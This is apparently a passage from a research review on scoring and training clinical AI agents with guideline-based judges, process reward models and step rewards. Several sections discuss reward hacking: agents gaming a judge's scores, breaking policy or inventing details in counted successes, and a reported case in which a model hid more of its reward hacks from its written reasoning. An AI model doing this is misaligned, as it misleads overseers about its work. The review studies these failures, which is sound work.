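|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Med-PRM | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zheng and colleagues' PRM | 75.1% | 73.1% |
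| Meerkat-8B | Med-PRM | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Meerkat-8B | Zheng and colleagues' PRM | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| UltraMedical-8B | Med-PRM | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| UltraMedical-8B | Zheng and colleagues' PRM | 78.0% | 78.8% |

With the first two answering models, the votes were almost equally accurate, so the comparison is reasonable even though the solutions were separate samples. Med-PRM chose better answers for both, although it is much worse at marking steps in MedPRMBench. With UltraMedical-8B, each PRM beat its vote by 0.8 points, but the votes were 2.4 points apart, so those results are harder to compare. The labels probably explain Med-PRM's advantage with the first two models. Med-PRM's judge had the correct answer and marked down steps that conflicted with it, so Med-PRM could learn what solutions with correct answers look like. In MedPRMBench, some solutions with planted errors still reach the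 right answer, so a bad step there is a weaker sign of a wrong answer. A hospital may need a different scorer for reviewing an agent's steps than for picking the best of several diagnoses.

A vote weighted by the PRM's scores works better than the PRM alone. Zheng and colleagues found that the weighted vote also scored higher than a plain vote in all six of their tests, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 points, and only one of the gains was statistically significant.

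Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, compared four scorers in a different role, as the source of step rewards for models that answer questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini, a general model that they prompted but didn't train, gave the best results. Two open models, MedGemma-27B and Qwen3-VL-30B, came next, and the fourth scorer did notably worse. This favours prompting a strong general model over using a weaker scorer, but it isn't evidence against training, because Jung and colleagues left a task-specific PRM to future work. Their judge also had the correct answer and a reference explanation for every question, neither of which exists for a new patient.

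### Labels, updates and running costs

GLEAN needs no step labels, only about 100 trajectories with known diagnoses. A PRM needs thousands of marked steps, which a model can now mark cheaply, though the labels are worse. In MedPRMBench, a PRM trained on data that physicians hadn't reviewed caught a smaller share of wrong steps (down 6.6 points) and raised false alarms on 5.6% of flawless solutions, up from 2.1%.

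A PRM is harder to update when guidelines change. When American advice on diverticulitis changed in 2026, a hospital using GLEAN could have replaced the document and got scores based on the new text the same day. A PRM without retrieval would keep scoring by the old advice until someone relabelled the relevant steps and retrained it. Sohn and colleagues present their design as a partial solution, since only the scorer needs retraining, not the answering model. Their scorer and Med-PRM could also use the new text immediately, but both were trained on labels based on the old text. Neither group tested what happens when the retrieved text contradicts the training labels. GLEAN carries a similar risk because its judge also learned older medical advice during training, but the earlier test with an empty placeholder showed that the guideline text strongly influences its ratings.

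A reviewer who disagrees with a PRM's score has little to examine. Retrieval helps by showing which passages the model was given, but not which sentence affected the score. GLEAN is only slightly better, because it gives a number for each step and the name of a document. A compiled rule or a rubric criterion is more useful than either for a hospital that has to justify overruling an agent.

PRMs take much less compute to run. Med-PRM scores all the steps of a solution in a single pass of at most 4,096 tokens, while GLEAN needs more than five times as many tokens even with one guideline. Scoring during generation reduces this advantage considerably, because the scorer has to rate dozens of candidates at every step.

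Learned scorers are also unreliable outside the field they were trained in. The best mathematical PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested on medical solutions caught only 31.7% of the wrong steps. Their own medical PRM did about as well on one mathematical test as some PRMs trained for mathematics. But a Llama model they trained on the same medical data scored slightly higher on medicine (87.2) and less than half as high on that mathematical test (25.2, compared with 55.3). A good score in one field doesn't show how a PRM will do in another. Even within medicine, Wang and colleagues expect that a new specialty might need a new definition of a step.

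GLEAN should adapt more easily, since a new field mainly requires new documents, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on only three abdominal diseases at one hospital.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would train a PRM on the kind of trajectories it has to score. The simulated clinic that Zhang and colleagues used could supply them. A judge model with access to guidelines could label the training steps, as in Med-PRM, though the restrictions on the hospital data would require an open model. The PRM and GLEAN's judge should start from the same model, read the same guidelines and use the same 100 trajectories for calibration. Training the PRM on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories would then show how many labels it needs to overtake GLEAN, if it ever does.

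The test set needs clinicians' marks for each step as well as the final diagnosis, because MedPRMBench shows that a scorer can do well on one and badly on the other. With three ratings per step, 300 trajectories of average length would take about 4,200 ratings, roughly as many as the cardiology audit collected.

Two further conditions would test the main arguments for keeping the guideline. In one, the PRM would be trained without appendicitis cases and then used to score them. In the other, the researchers would reverse a guideline recommendation, such as the advice on antibiotics, and check whether each scorer's ratings changed with it. If a PRM trained on a few thousand trajectories outperformed GLEAN in both conditions, the main remaining reason to have a judge read the guideline at every step would be that this approach needs so few labels. Results so far make it more likely that the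 PRM would do better on familiar diseases and GLEAN on new diseases and revised advice.

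## Whether following the guideline shows that the agent is right

A scorer could detect every departure from a guideline without showing whether those departures were mistakes. Results so far are mixed. GLEAN's scores were higher for runs that ended in a correct diagnosis, but Chen and colleagues found that following a MEGA-CDP pathway was only loosely related to reaching the right conclusion.

Sceptics would expect following the guideline to be only loosely related to being right. They argue that good clinicians reach sound decisions in different ways, that panels write guidelines for typical patients, and that a checklist rewards thoroughness over judgement.

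### Sound decisions by different routes

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning*, object to tests that compare a model's decision with one reference answer when doctors could defend several. Such a test marks a badly reasoned answer correct if it happens to match and a well-reasoned one wrong if it doesn't. Scoring the steps may not fix this. They argue that "step matching" just replaces answer matching if the scorer accepts only one pathway.

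Their example is a 63-year-old man with lung cancer that has spread to one group of lymph nodes and that surgeons might be able to remove. Some clinicians would give drugs first and then operate, while others would choose chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. Both groups can cite their evidence, the side effects they expect and what the patient wants. A scorer with a single reference pathway would mark one group wrong from the point where the two treatment plans differ.

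Zhou and colleagues support this with two studies of molecular tumour boards, panels that recommend cancer drugs based on a tumour's genetic changes. In an American study, a second review of the same cases fully or partly agreed with the first 79% of the time and disagreed in the rest, often about the strength of the evidence. In Japan, 12 boards assessed the same 50 simulated cases. On average, they agreed with a central panel's recommendations 62% of the time, and much less often when the evidence was weak.

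Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these figures show that experts disagree, not that all of them are right. Tumour boards also work where there is little evidence, so experts should disagree less often about a scan for abdominal pain. The article is an opinion piece without an experiment of its own. Some of its authors work for Baichuan, which develops medical language models and has an interest in how people score them.

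Different paths can lead to the same answer, which Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) call path multiplicity in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. In one of their examples, British and Brazilian guidelines support the same use of a blood test for heart damage through different sequences of considerations. They also describe a path–answer gap, in which a valid path ends at a test or an eligibility check that doesn't settle what the patient needs. Whether an agent followed the reference path therefore doesn't establish whether its answer is right.

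### Patients with more than one disease

Most guidelines deal with one disease at a time. According to *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines*, nine out of ten patients in general practice have more than one chronic condition. It describes a 2005 exercise in which Cynthia Boyd and colleagues added up the guideline recommendations for an invented 79-year-old woman with several diseases. She would have had to take 12 drugs in 19 doses and follow a complicated regimen of other measures. According to *The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, the evidence behind the guidelines is also weaker for such patients, because researchers often exclude them from trials.

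Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) studied the problem more systematically in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*. A general practitioner and two pharmacists listed the long-term drugs recommended in 12 NICE guidelines. They then used the standard British drug reference to look for dangerous combinations involving the drugs for three of the diseases.

| Guideline | Potentially serious interactions between two drugs | Recommended drugs that clash with another disease |
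|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 133 | 32 |
| Heart failure | 111 | 10 |
| Depression | 89 | 6 |

The diabetes guideline mentioned two of its 133 drug interactions, and the heart failure guideline mentioned none of its 111. Nearly all the clashes with another disease involved chronic kidney disease.

The table counts possible pairs of drugs and doesn't show how many patients were harmed. Only about a fifth of the drug interactions involved a drug recommended for nearly everyone with the disease, and "potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. Dumbreck and colleagues also warn that studies of single invented patients, like Boyd's, probably overstate the problem.

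Even so, these interactions show a weakness in scoring one step against one guideline. Suppose an agent treats a patient with diabetes, heart failure and depression, and prescribes exactly what each guideline recommends. Every prescription scores well, even if two of the drugs are dangerous together. An agent that leaves out one of them to avoid the interaction loses marks. This weakness especially affects GLEAN, which chooses its documents based on the agent's main diagnosis, so its judge might receive nothing about the other two diseases.

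A scorer could also check prescriptions against a drug reference, which is also an expert document. That would catch many dangerous pairs of drugs, but someone would still have to decide which of the two recommendations to set aside.

### What a checklist rewards

Medical schools have tested scoring by checklist on people. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and carry out a task at each, such as interviewing an actor playing a patient. Examiners tick off items on a checklist, give broader ratings, or do both.

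*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that checklist scores did not rise with experience. The study became the main basis for a common belief that examiners' ratings, unlike checklists, can detect expertise.

To find what the checklists were missing, the same group filmed 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 qualified family doctors, each in two 15-minute interviews, and classified everything they said (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*). Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the qualified doctors'. The rest included explanations, summaries and expressions of empathy, which get no credit on a checklist that counts questions. But the differences between the groups were slight. Only the use of summaries differed significantly, and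 the other patterns were too subtle to count or classify. It would therefore have been hard to build a better automatic measure from these results.

About twenty years later, Wood and Pugh questioned whether the original finding was general, because it came from only two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is good evidence that checklists can track progress during training, but weaker evidence about experienced doctors, because everyone in the study was a resident.

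An agent's score also depends heavily on who writes the list. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count.

The sceptics' point may apply more strongly to AI agents than to medical students, because the students have only 15 minutes. An agent can ask the woman with abdominal pain 40 questions and order an ultrasound, a CT scan and an MRI. If the checklist contains only things that should be done, this agent scores as well as one that asks the right eight questions and orders one scan. Adding criteria against unnecessary tests and treatments, such as the American advice on antibiotics, would fix this.

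### Doing better than the guideline

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents evidence that something can outperform an expert document, which would be impossible if agreement with the document were the highest standard. The paper's system, AgentScore, writes short checklists that predict what will happen to patients. GPT-5 proposes yes/no rules, such as a threshold for a laboratory result, without seeing any individual's records. An ordinary program tests each rule on patient data and drops those that predict poorly or duplicate another rule. Further calls to the model reject implausible rules and select up to six, each worth one point.

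One checklist for predicting deaths in intensive care was developed using data from one hospital and tested at another. It had a higher AUROC than SOFA and SAPS-I, two widely used scores for critically ill patients. Another checklist, developed using data from British cystic fibrosis patients, predicted deaths among Canadian patients better than common criteria for lung transplantation.

The older scores were a fairly weak comparison for the checklist. SAPS-I dates from 1984, and SOFA was designed in 1996 to describe organ failure. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also fitted their checklist to deaths at the first hospital, but could adjust only the cut-off of the older scores.

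A rule can also predict outcomes well without being good advice. The cystic fibrosis checklist adds a point if a patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital or 20 days at home. Patients who need that much treatment are very ill, so the rule predicts death well. A step scorer that used this rule to judge treatment would penalise agents for treating serious infections. AgentScore therefore shows that data can improve on experts' risk scores, but not that experts recommend the wrong treatments.

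The data also mattered more than the model's medical knowledge. On eight other prediction tasks, AgentScore's average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 when a model wrote the rules without testing them on patient data.

The second piece of evidence comes from Kenya. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared 51 doctors with five language models, all since superseded, on 507 cases written by nurses. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them. A higher rating is better for every quality in the table.

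| Quality | Doctors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Nothing critical left out | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Nothing irrelevant included | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Median length in words | 100 | 377–1,015 |

The ratings may mostly reflect how complete the written answers were. The doctors wrote by hand and as if advising a nurse, so they could leave out what any nurse knows. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines where appropriate. In defence of guideline scoring, the doctors' advice may really have been worse. More than half of them had under a year's experience, and the physicians also rated the doctors' advice as more likely to cause harm.

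The study can't show whether an agent that follows the guideline is right, because the cases had no real patients whose recovery could be checked. The same physicians rated both guideline agreement and harm, so one rating doesn't independently confirm the other. The physicians also agreed only weakly with each other, with kappas from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that low scores may reflect sensible adjustments to scarce resources. The results do show that models no longer lag behind practising doctors in agreement with guidelines, as rated by physicians.

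### Judging a step by its effect on the result

An alternative is to ignore the guideline and measure what a step changes. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of trajectories that begin with the same steps. If one trajectory consists of steps a, b and c, and the other adds k at the end, the marginal contribution of k is the second trajectory's value minus the first's. The steps are written inferences in answers to medical questions, so the model doesn't order tests or treat anyone.

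A step counts as a key driver if it adds at least 0.05 to the value and the trajectory's conclusion closely matches the reference answer. A step is detrimental if it lowers the value by more than 0.02. Of all steps, 15.3% were key drivers and 18.5% were detrimental. The second step added the most value, 0.261 on average.

The method depends on what "value" means. A small judge model, Qwen3-8B, rates each trajectory on several qualities, and the ratings form a weighted sum $S$. Coherence has a weight of 0.30, while agreement with the correct answer has a weight of only 0.10. Penalties for invented facts and invalid steps are subtracted, and the value is

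$$V=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10S}}$$

A trajectory with full marks for everything has $S=1$ and a value of 0.99995. If its answer is completely wrong but the other ratings stay the same, $S$ is 0.9 and the value is 0.99988. This also happens in practice. Zhu and colleagues found a group of "coherent but wrong" trajectories, 12.4% of the total, with an average value of 0.942 although their answers mostly failed to match the reference. (The total includes trajectories with planted errors, so ordinary runs may have a different share.)

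The marginal contributions therefore mainly measure how a step changes the judge's assessment of the reasoning. Three geriatricians gave higher ratings to trajectories with higher values, but they rated qualities such as evidence and professionalism, not whether the answer was correct.

Measuring a step's effect on real outcomes would be better, and the sampled labels for process reward models come close to this, but it would undervalue precautions. Suppose a safety check prevents serious harm in one patient out of 50 and changes nothing for the other 49. If preventing the harm counts as 1, the check's average contribution is 0.02. That is less than half of what Zhu and colleagues require of a key driver, although no sensible hospital would drop the check. Guideline panels can recommend such checks because they consider many patients at once.

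### Accepting justified departures

Defenders of guideline scoring can reply that a scorer need not accept only one route. When Shen and colleagues tested MedGuideX, they told their judge models to give credit for any equivalent valid route. If the source was ambiguous or conflicted with the reference answer, the judges flagged the case for review.

Bhatt and Zitnik automate this idea in GUIDER, a training method. A model proposes several paths for each case, and the reward for the agent's path $\hat z$ depends on its similarity to all of them:

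$$R(\hat z)=\sum_m w_m\,s_m\,J(\hat z,z^{(m)})$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of the annotated reference path that proposal $m$ covers, and $w_m$ is a weight that increases with $s_m$. $J$ is the number of distinct words the two paths share divided by the number of distinct words in the two paths combined.

Suppose that "examination, blood tests, CT scan" and "examination, ultrasound scan" are both acceptable, and the first is the annotated reference. If the model proposes both and the scaling constants are 1, an agent that takes the first route gets 0.71 and an agent that takes the second gets 0.38. The second agent gets 53% of the first agent's reward, which is better than the 40% it would get if the reference were the only path. But an equally good route still loses almost half the reward, because the weight of each proposal depends on the annotated reference.

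Comparing words is also risky. GUIDER ignores words of one or two letters, so "antibiotics" and "no antibiotics" count as identical.

Another reply is to add a separate criterion for whether the agent has a good reason to depart from the guideline. Zhou and colleagues propose a rubric that gives 0 to 2 points for each of six things: spotting missing information, using evidence, comparing alternatives, weighing risks, considering the patient's preferences, and respecting safety and guideline limits. An agent that makes an unsafe recommendation or invents evidence fails, whatever its total score. In the lung cancer case, an agent could score 12 out of 12 recommending either treatment.

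The rubric is preliminary, and it may reward thorough writing as much as the checklists do. A 100-word note from a Kenyan doctor would probably score badly. A model may also choose an action first and find a reason later. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend checking the sources and changing details of the case. If an agent says it prescribed antibiotics because the patient is frail, an evaluator can describe the same patient as fit and run the agent again. If the agent still prescribes them, frailty was probably not the reason.

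### Compliance for its own sake

Some rules matter even when breaking them does no visible harm. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, the agent broke company policy, misstated it, invented details or ignored what the customer wanted. When these runs were disqualified, the share of tasks that the models completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%.

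These "corrupt successes" include poor service as well as broken rules, so the figures overstate how often agents did something forbidden. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. Cao and colleagues also found that some task definitions omitted legitimate solutions, so the objection to single reference paths applies to customer service too.

A medical guideline is evidence about what is likely to help a patient, and it can be wrong. A company's refund policy, by contrast, determines what the agent is authorised to do. If an agent skips the eligibility check and the customer turns out to be eligible, the refund is correct only by luck, and the company has lost a safeguard against fraud. Hospitals also have rules of this kind, such as confirming a patient's identity before giving a drug.

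### How much a departure tells a reviewer

The most modest defence is that a low score only means someone should review the decision. How useful such a review is depends on how often sound decisions depart from the guideline. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are unsound, and the scorer flags every departure. The 38% in the second row is the rate at which the Japanese tumour boards differed from the central panel. The other rates are invented.

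| Setting | Unsound decisions that depart | Sound decisions that depart | Decisions flagged | Flagged decisions that are unsound | Unflagged decisions that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disease, strong evidence | 80% | 5% | 125 | 64% | 2% |
| Experts divided | 80% | 38% | 422 | 19% | 3% |
| Several diseases | 30% | 20% | 210 | 14% | 9% |

In the first setting, the defenders have the better case, because most flags mark real mistakes and few mistakes go unflagged. Zhou and colleagues accept reference answers for tasks like this, including cancer staging and narrow diagnostic questions. A fixed company policy is an even clearer example, because a sound decision always follows it unless the policy allows exceptions.

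Where experts are divided, an agent's agreement with the guideline is still reassuring, but a departure from it is weak evidence of a mistake. Reviewers would have to read 422 flagged decisions to find 80 mistakes, and might soon start to ignore the flags. If the scorer gave credit for justified alternatives, it would flag fewer sound decisions.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for patients with several diseases. A decision that follows the guideline is unsound 9% of the time, barely less than the 10% for all decisions, because the worst mistakes may come from following every guideline at once. Accepting more ways of following a single guideline would not help, since the scorer also has to account for the patient's other diseases and drugs.

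## Training agents on step scores

A flaw in a step score does limited damage when people use the score only to check an agent's work, but it can do more when developers train the agent on the score. Suppose a judge model overrates any prescription that follows the sentence "the findings are typical", and an agent writes that sentence in one run out of 100. A reviewer who checks those 100 runs gets one misleading score. If a developer uses the same score as the agent's reward, training makes the steps in that run more likely. After enough updates, the agent may write the sentence before every prescription, and most of the judge's scores for prescriptions would then be misleading even though the judge hasn't changed.

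Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because GRPO reinforces any behavior that earns an above-average reward.

Rewarding only the final answer also has a problem, as the early antibiotics in the earlier GRPO example showed. FaithMed's training gains suggest that step rewards can help with this. However, training on whole-response rubrics was followed by looping, which SRaR reduced, and this suggests that a badly placed reward can reinforce a bad habit.

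### An expert procedure as the reward

The experiment with the reward most closely tied to a written procedure comes from genetics. ClinGen, which assesses whether particular genes cause particular diseases, has a standard operating procedure that sorts experimental evidence into six categories. One covers animal and cell models of the disease, and another covers rescue experiments, in which restoring the gene reverses the damage. Experts then place the gene in one of five classes, from "No Known Disease Relationship" to "Definitive".

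Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Korean guideline panel, trained an agent to do this work and described it in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*. A supervisor model reads the abstracts of the relevant articles and decides which of six specialist sub-agents should read which article in full. It sends all its calls at once, reads the sub-agents' reports and chooses a class. ClinGen's records show which categories of evidence the experts found in which articles, and therefore which calls the supervisor should have made.

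The process reward starts from the F1 overlap between the supervisor's calls $C$ and the correct calls $C^*$:

$$s=\frac{2\,|C\cap C^*|}{|C|+|C^*|},\qquad R_{\text{proc}}=8s^3-4$$

A call counts only if both the sub-agent and the article are right. The system also deducts 0.5 for each malformed call and keeps the result between −4 and 4. For example, if the experts found an animal model and a rescue experiment in one article and gene expression evidence in another, three calls are correct.

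| Supervisor's calls | Correct calls | F1 | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right three | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| The right three and one unnecessary one | 3 of 4 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Two of the right three and two unnecessary ones | 2 of 4 | 0.57 | −2.5 |
| All six sub-agents on both articles | 3 of 12 | 0.40 | −3.5 |

In the third row, for example, F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57. Calling everything finds all the evidence but gets the lowest reward in the table. Cubing F1 makes improvements near a perfect score worth the most, so moving from the second row to the first gains three points, compared with one point for moving from the fourth to the third.

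The outcome reward is 4 for the right class and falls by 2 for each class the answer is off by. The combined reward gives the two parts equal weight. Lee and colleagues trained on 931 gene–disease pairs and tested on 220 pairs from expert panels whose work was not in the training data. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3. Evidence F1 measures how well the detailed evidence types that the sub-agents reported match the experts' records.

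| Model | Reward during training | Accuracy | Call F1 | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 0.314 | 0.467 | 0.353 |
| 1.7B | Outcome only | 0.786 | 0.383 | 0.184 |
| 1.7B | Combined | 0.750 | 0.485 | 0.501 |
| 4B | None | 0.195 | 0.504 | 0.417 |
| 4B | Outcome only | 0.732 | 0.479 | 0.392 |
| 4B | Combined | 0.732 | 0.588 | 0.520 |
| 8B | None | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| 8B | Outcome only | 0.705 | 0.426 | 0.396 |
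| 8B | Combined | 0.718 | 0.611 | 0.542 |

Outcome-only training raised the 4B model's accuracy from 0.195, about chance for five classes, to 0.732, but its evidence F1 fell slightly, from 0.417 to 0.392. The combined reward raised evidence F1 to 0.520. The abstract lists an accuracy of 0.750 with that F1, but the detailed results list 0.732. The 4B system reached 0.750 only when its sub-agents had extra training, and its evidence F1 was then 0.512.

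The process reward therefore improved the process without making the answers much better or worse. Lee and colleagues also trained a single agent without sub-agents at each size. The combined reward gave higher accuracy than outcome-only training in four of the six comparisons, but only by one, one, three and seven cases out of 220.

The answers depend little on the evidence. After outcome-only training, the 1.7B system had the highest accuracy in the table but the lowest evidence F1. It may have learned how common each class is, or which kinds of genes tend to be "Definitive". The task encourages such shortcuts because the agent has to predict a class from only part of the evidence that experts consider under ClinGen's procedure. The experiment left out the genetic evidence.

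Evidence F1 is a reasonably independent check, because the reward covered only the supervisor's calls and not what the sub-agents found. Using the method in other fields would require a finished expert record for every training case, which few guidelines can supply. The method also treats that record as complete, so if the experts stopped looking once they had enough evidence, an agent that finds more loses marks.

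### Paying for informative questions

The ClinGen supervisor makes all its calls in one batch, so it never has to decide when to stop gathering information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studies that decision in three simulated tasks: reviewing medication refills, diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. Each simulated patient has a hidden level of risk and a set of yes/no findings. The agent, based on MedGemma-4B, asks about one finding at a time until it commits to an action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 per question. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best strategy exactly.

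In the diagnostic task, outcome-only training raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285 but cut the number of questions per patient from 2.5 to 1.8, further below the best strategy's average of about 3.9. Each question always carries a penalty but helps only when the answer changes the decision, so asking fewer questions is an easy way to raise the average reward. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best strategy asks four questions and starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17.

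Murphy and Saenz then added credit for questions that reduce uncertainty. They measured uncertainty as the entropy $H$ of the probabilities of the possible risk levels, and the training reward became

$$R_{\text{train}}=\text{value of action}-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_t(H_{t-1}-H_t)$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be at moderate or high risk, and an answer makes high risk 90% likely. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, so with $\lambda=0.2$ the question earns 0.07 and costs 0.03. A repeated question earns nothing. The terms in the sum cancel except for the first and last entropies, so the total credit depends only on how much the agent learned over the whole conversation. GRPO then uses one reward for the whole conversation, and the agent still gets no separate signal about which question helped.

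Murphy and Saenz used the credit only in training and tested every agent on the original reward. In the diagnostic task, the credit raised that reward from 0.285 to 0.313, averaged over three training runs. The gain was clearest among the 35 moderate-risk patients. The share of them for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best strategy's reward rose from 0.38 to 0.67. The agent still asked only 2.1 questions per patient, so it probably asked better ones. Only two of the 60 test patients were at high risk, so the results provide almost no evidence about emergencies.

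In the dosing task, the result depended on the size of the credit.

| Training | Questions per patient | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | −0.022 |
| Outcome only | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| Credit, λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| Credit, λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| Credit, λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best strategy asks 2.77 questions on average. The agent still asked too few with a small credit and asked too many with a large one. With the middle setting, it asked almost the right number but earned a lower reward than with outcome-only training, so the number of questions is a poor measure of their quality. The task also leaves little room for improvement, since the best strategy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075. Each setting had a single training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

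The credit didn't reliably preserve good habits either. In the refill task, the agent first imitated careful reviews. Its reward on high-risk patients then fell from 0.195 to 0.032 after outcome-only training and to 0.043 after training with credit, while its overall average reward rose in both cases. These results also come from single runs, with seven high-risk patients.

None of these tasks uses a guideline. Entropy credit rewards any information about the patient's condition, even if it would not change the treatment. Guideline-based credit could be more selective, rewarding only the tests that a panel considers worthwhile. It would also be more practical, because a hospital doesn't know the exact probabilities that the simulator provides. But the size of the credit would matter just as much. If the credit for every recommended test exceeded the test's cost, the agent would learn to order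 all of them, including those whose clauses don't apply.

### Credit that depends on the final result

Another way to discourage pointless steps is to pay for evidence only when it accompanies a correct answer. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, did this with an agent that diagnoses rare diseases from published case reports. The agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and sends images to specialists for interpretation. For cases with images, the reward for the diagnosis is

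$$R=d\,(0.10+0.90\sqrt{c})$$

where $d$ is how correct the diagnosis is, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the share of the available image records for which the agent obtained a specialist's report. If there are four records, a fully correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with one and 1.00 with all four. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, however many reports the agent collected.

Training still works at the level of steps, although no step receives a positive reward of its own. It spreads the final reward back over the run, compares steps taken at similar stages of an investigation, and deducts 0.01 for an incorrectly formatted action.

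The 8-billion-parameter agent first learned to imitate consultations by larger models, after which it diagnosed 24.7% of 2,500 test cases correctly. After this training, it diagnosed 37.1% correctly. The share of cases with both a correct diagnosis and at least half of the available test findings rose from 18.8% to 32.5%. The main ablations remove other parts of the training but keep the evidence term, so they don't show how much that term contributed to the gain.

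The agent also became less efficient. It took 17.8 turns per case to examine and test the patient, up from 10.2, while the number of actions that revealed something new rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. The formula doesn't penalize tests, so an agent loses no points by investigating everything. The agent also got worse at catching images that showed the wrong part of the body, from 73.3% before training to 52.6% after.

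Two physicians reviewed 200 runs that the automatic scorer had accepted as correct. They gave 83.0% of the runs a 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis, and gave 67.0% at least a 4 on all three qualities they rated. The reviewed runs look sound, but without ratings from before training, it is unclear whether the reward is the reason.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with a one-line summary of a real patient, asks for details from the record and recommends a first treatment. The reward is also calculated only at the end, but it gives the process more weight. A judge model reads the whole trajectory and gives 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus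 0.2 if any request was malformed and 0.4 if the agent never made a recommendation.

The judge compares the run with the plan and reasoning that the patient's own oncologist documented, rather than with a guideline. Chen and colleagues chose this because oncologists often depart from guidelines to suit the patient. This addresses one of the sceptics' objections to guideline scoring, but it makes one doctor's decision the standard. The judge can partly offset this by giving substantial credit to clinically equivalent treatments.

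A single total can hide important differences between runs. A run that scores 5 for information, 1 for treatment and 3 for reasoning gets 0.6, and so does one that scores 1, 5 and 3. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each score separately before combining them. On 142 test patients, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 0.34 to 0.57 with GRPO and to 0.61 with GDPO, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. They trained the model only once with each method, and the reward collapsed late in the GRPO run.

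These scores come from the same kind of judging that supplied the training reward, so they can't show whether a model plans better or has learned what the judge scores highly. In a comparison on 34 patients, four oncologists averaged 2.68 points for reasoning, while the GDPO-trained model got 2.80 and GPT-5.2 got 3.00. The models may have explained their choices better than the oncologists did, or the judge may give higher scores to the way models write.

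The simplest design deducts a fixed amount when an agent breaks protocol. DoctorAgent-RL, a 2025 system by Feng and colleagues, trains a doctor agent in conversations with a simulated patient and rewards accurate diagnosis, gathering information and following protocol. According to Lee and colleagues, its penalties for breaking protocol are fixed. Under Murphy and Saenz's deduction of 0.03 per question, an agent that skips a four-question safety check avoids losing 0.12, so a fixed penalty of 0.1 would not deter it. The same penalty might be far too high for a harmless breach. The colon cancer planner's deduction for malformed requests applies only once per run, so it does not discourage further errors after the first.

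### When the reward reaches the written reasoning

All of these rewards depend at least partly on what an agent does. The colon cancer judge and FaithMed's rubric also score the agent's reasoning, and GLEAN's judge reads it at every step. Training on such scores pushes the agent to write reasoning that scores well, and reviewers would use that same reasoning to understand a decision.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions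 rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

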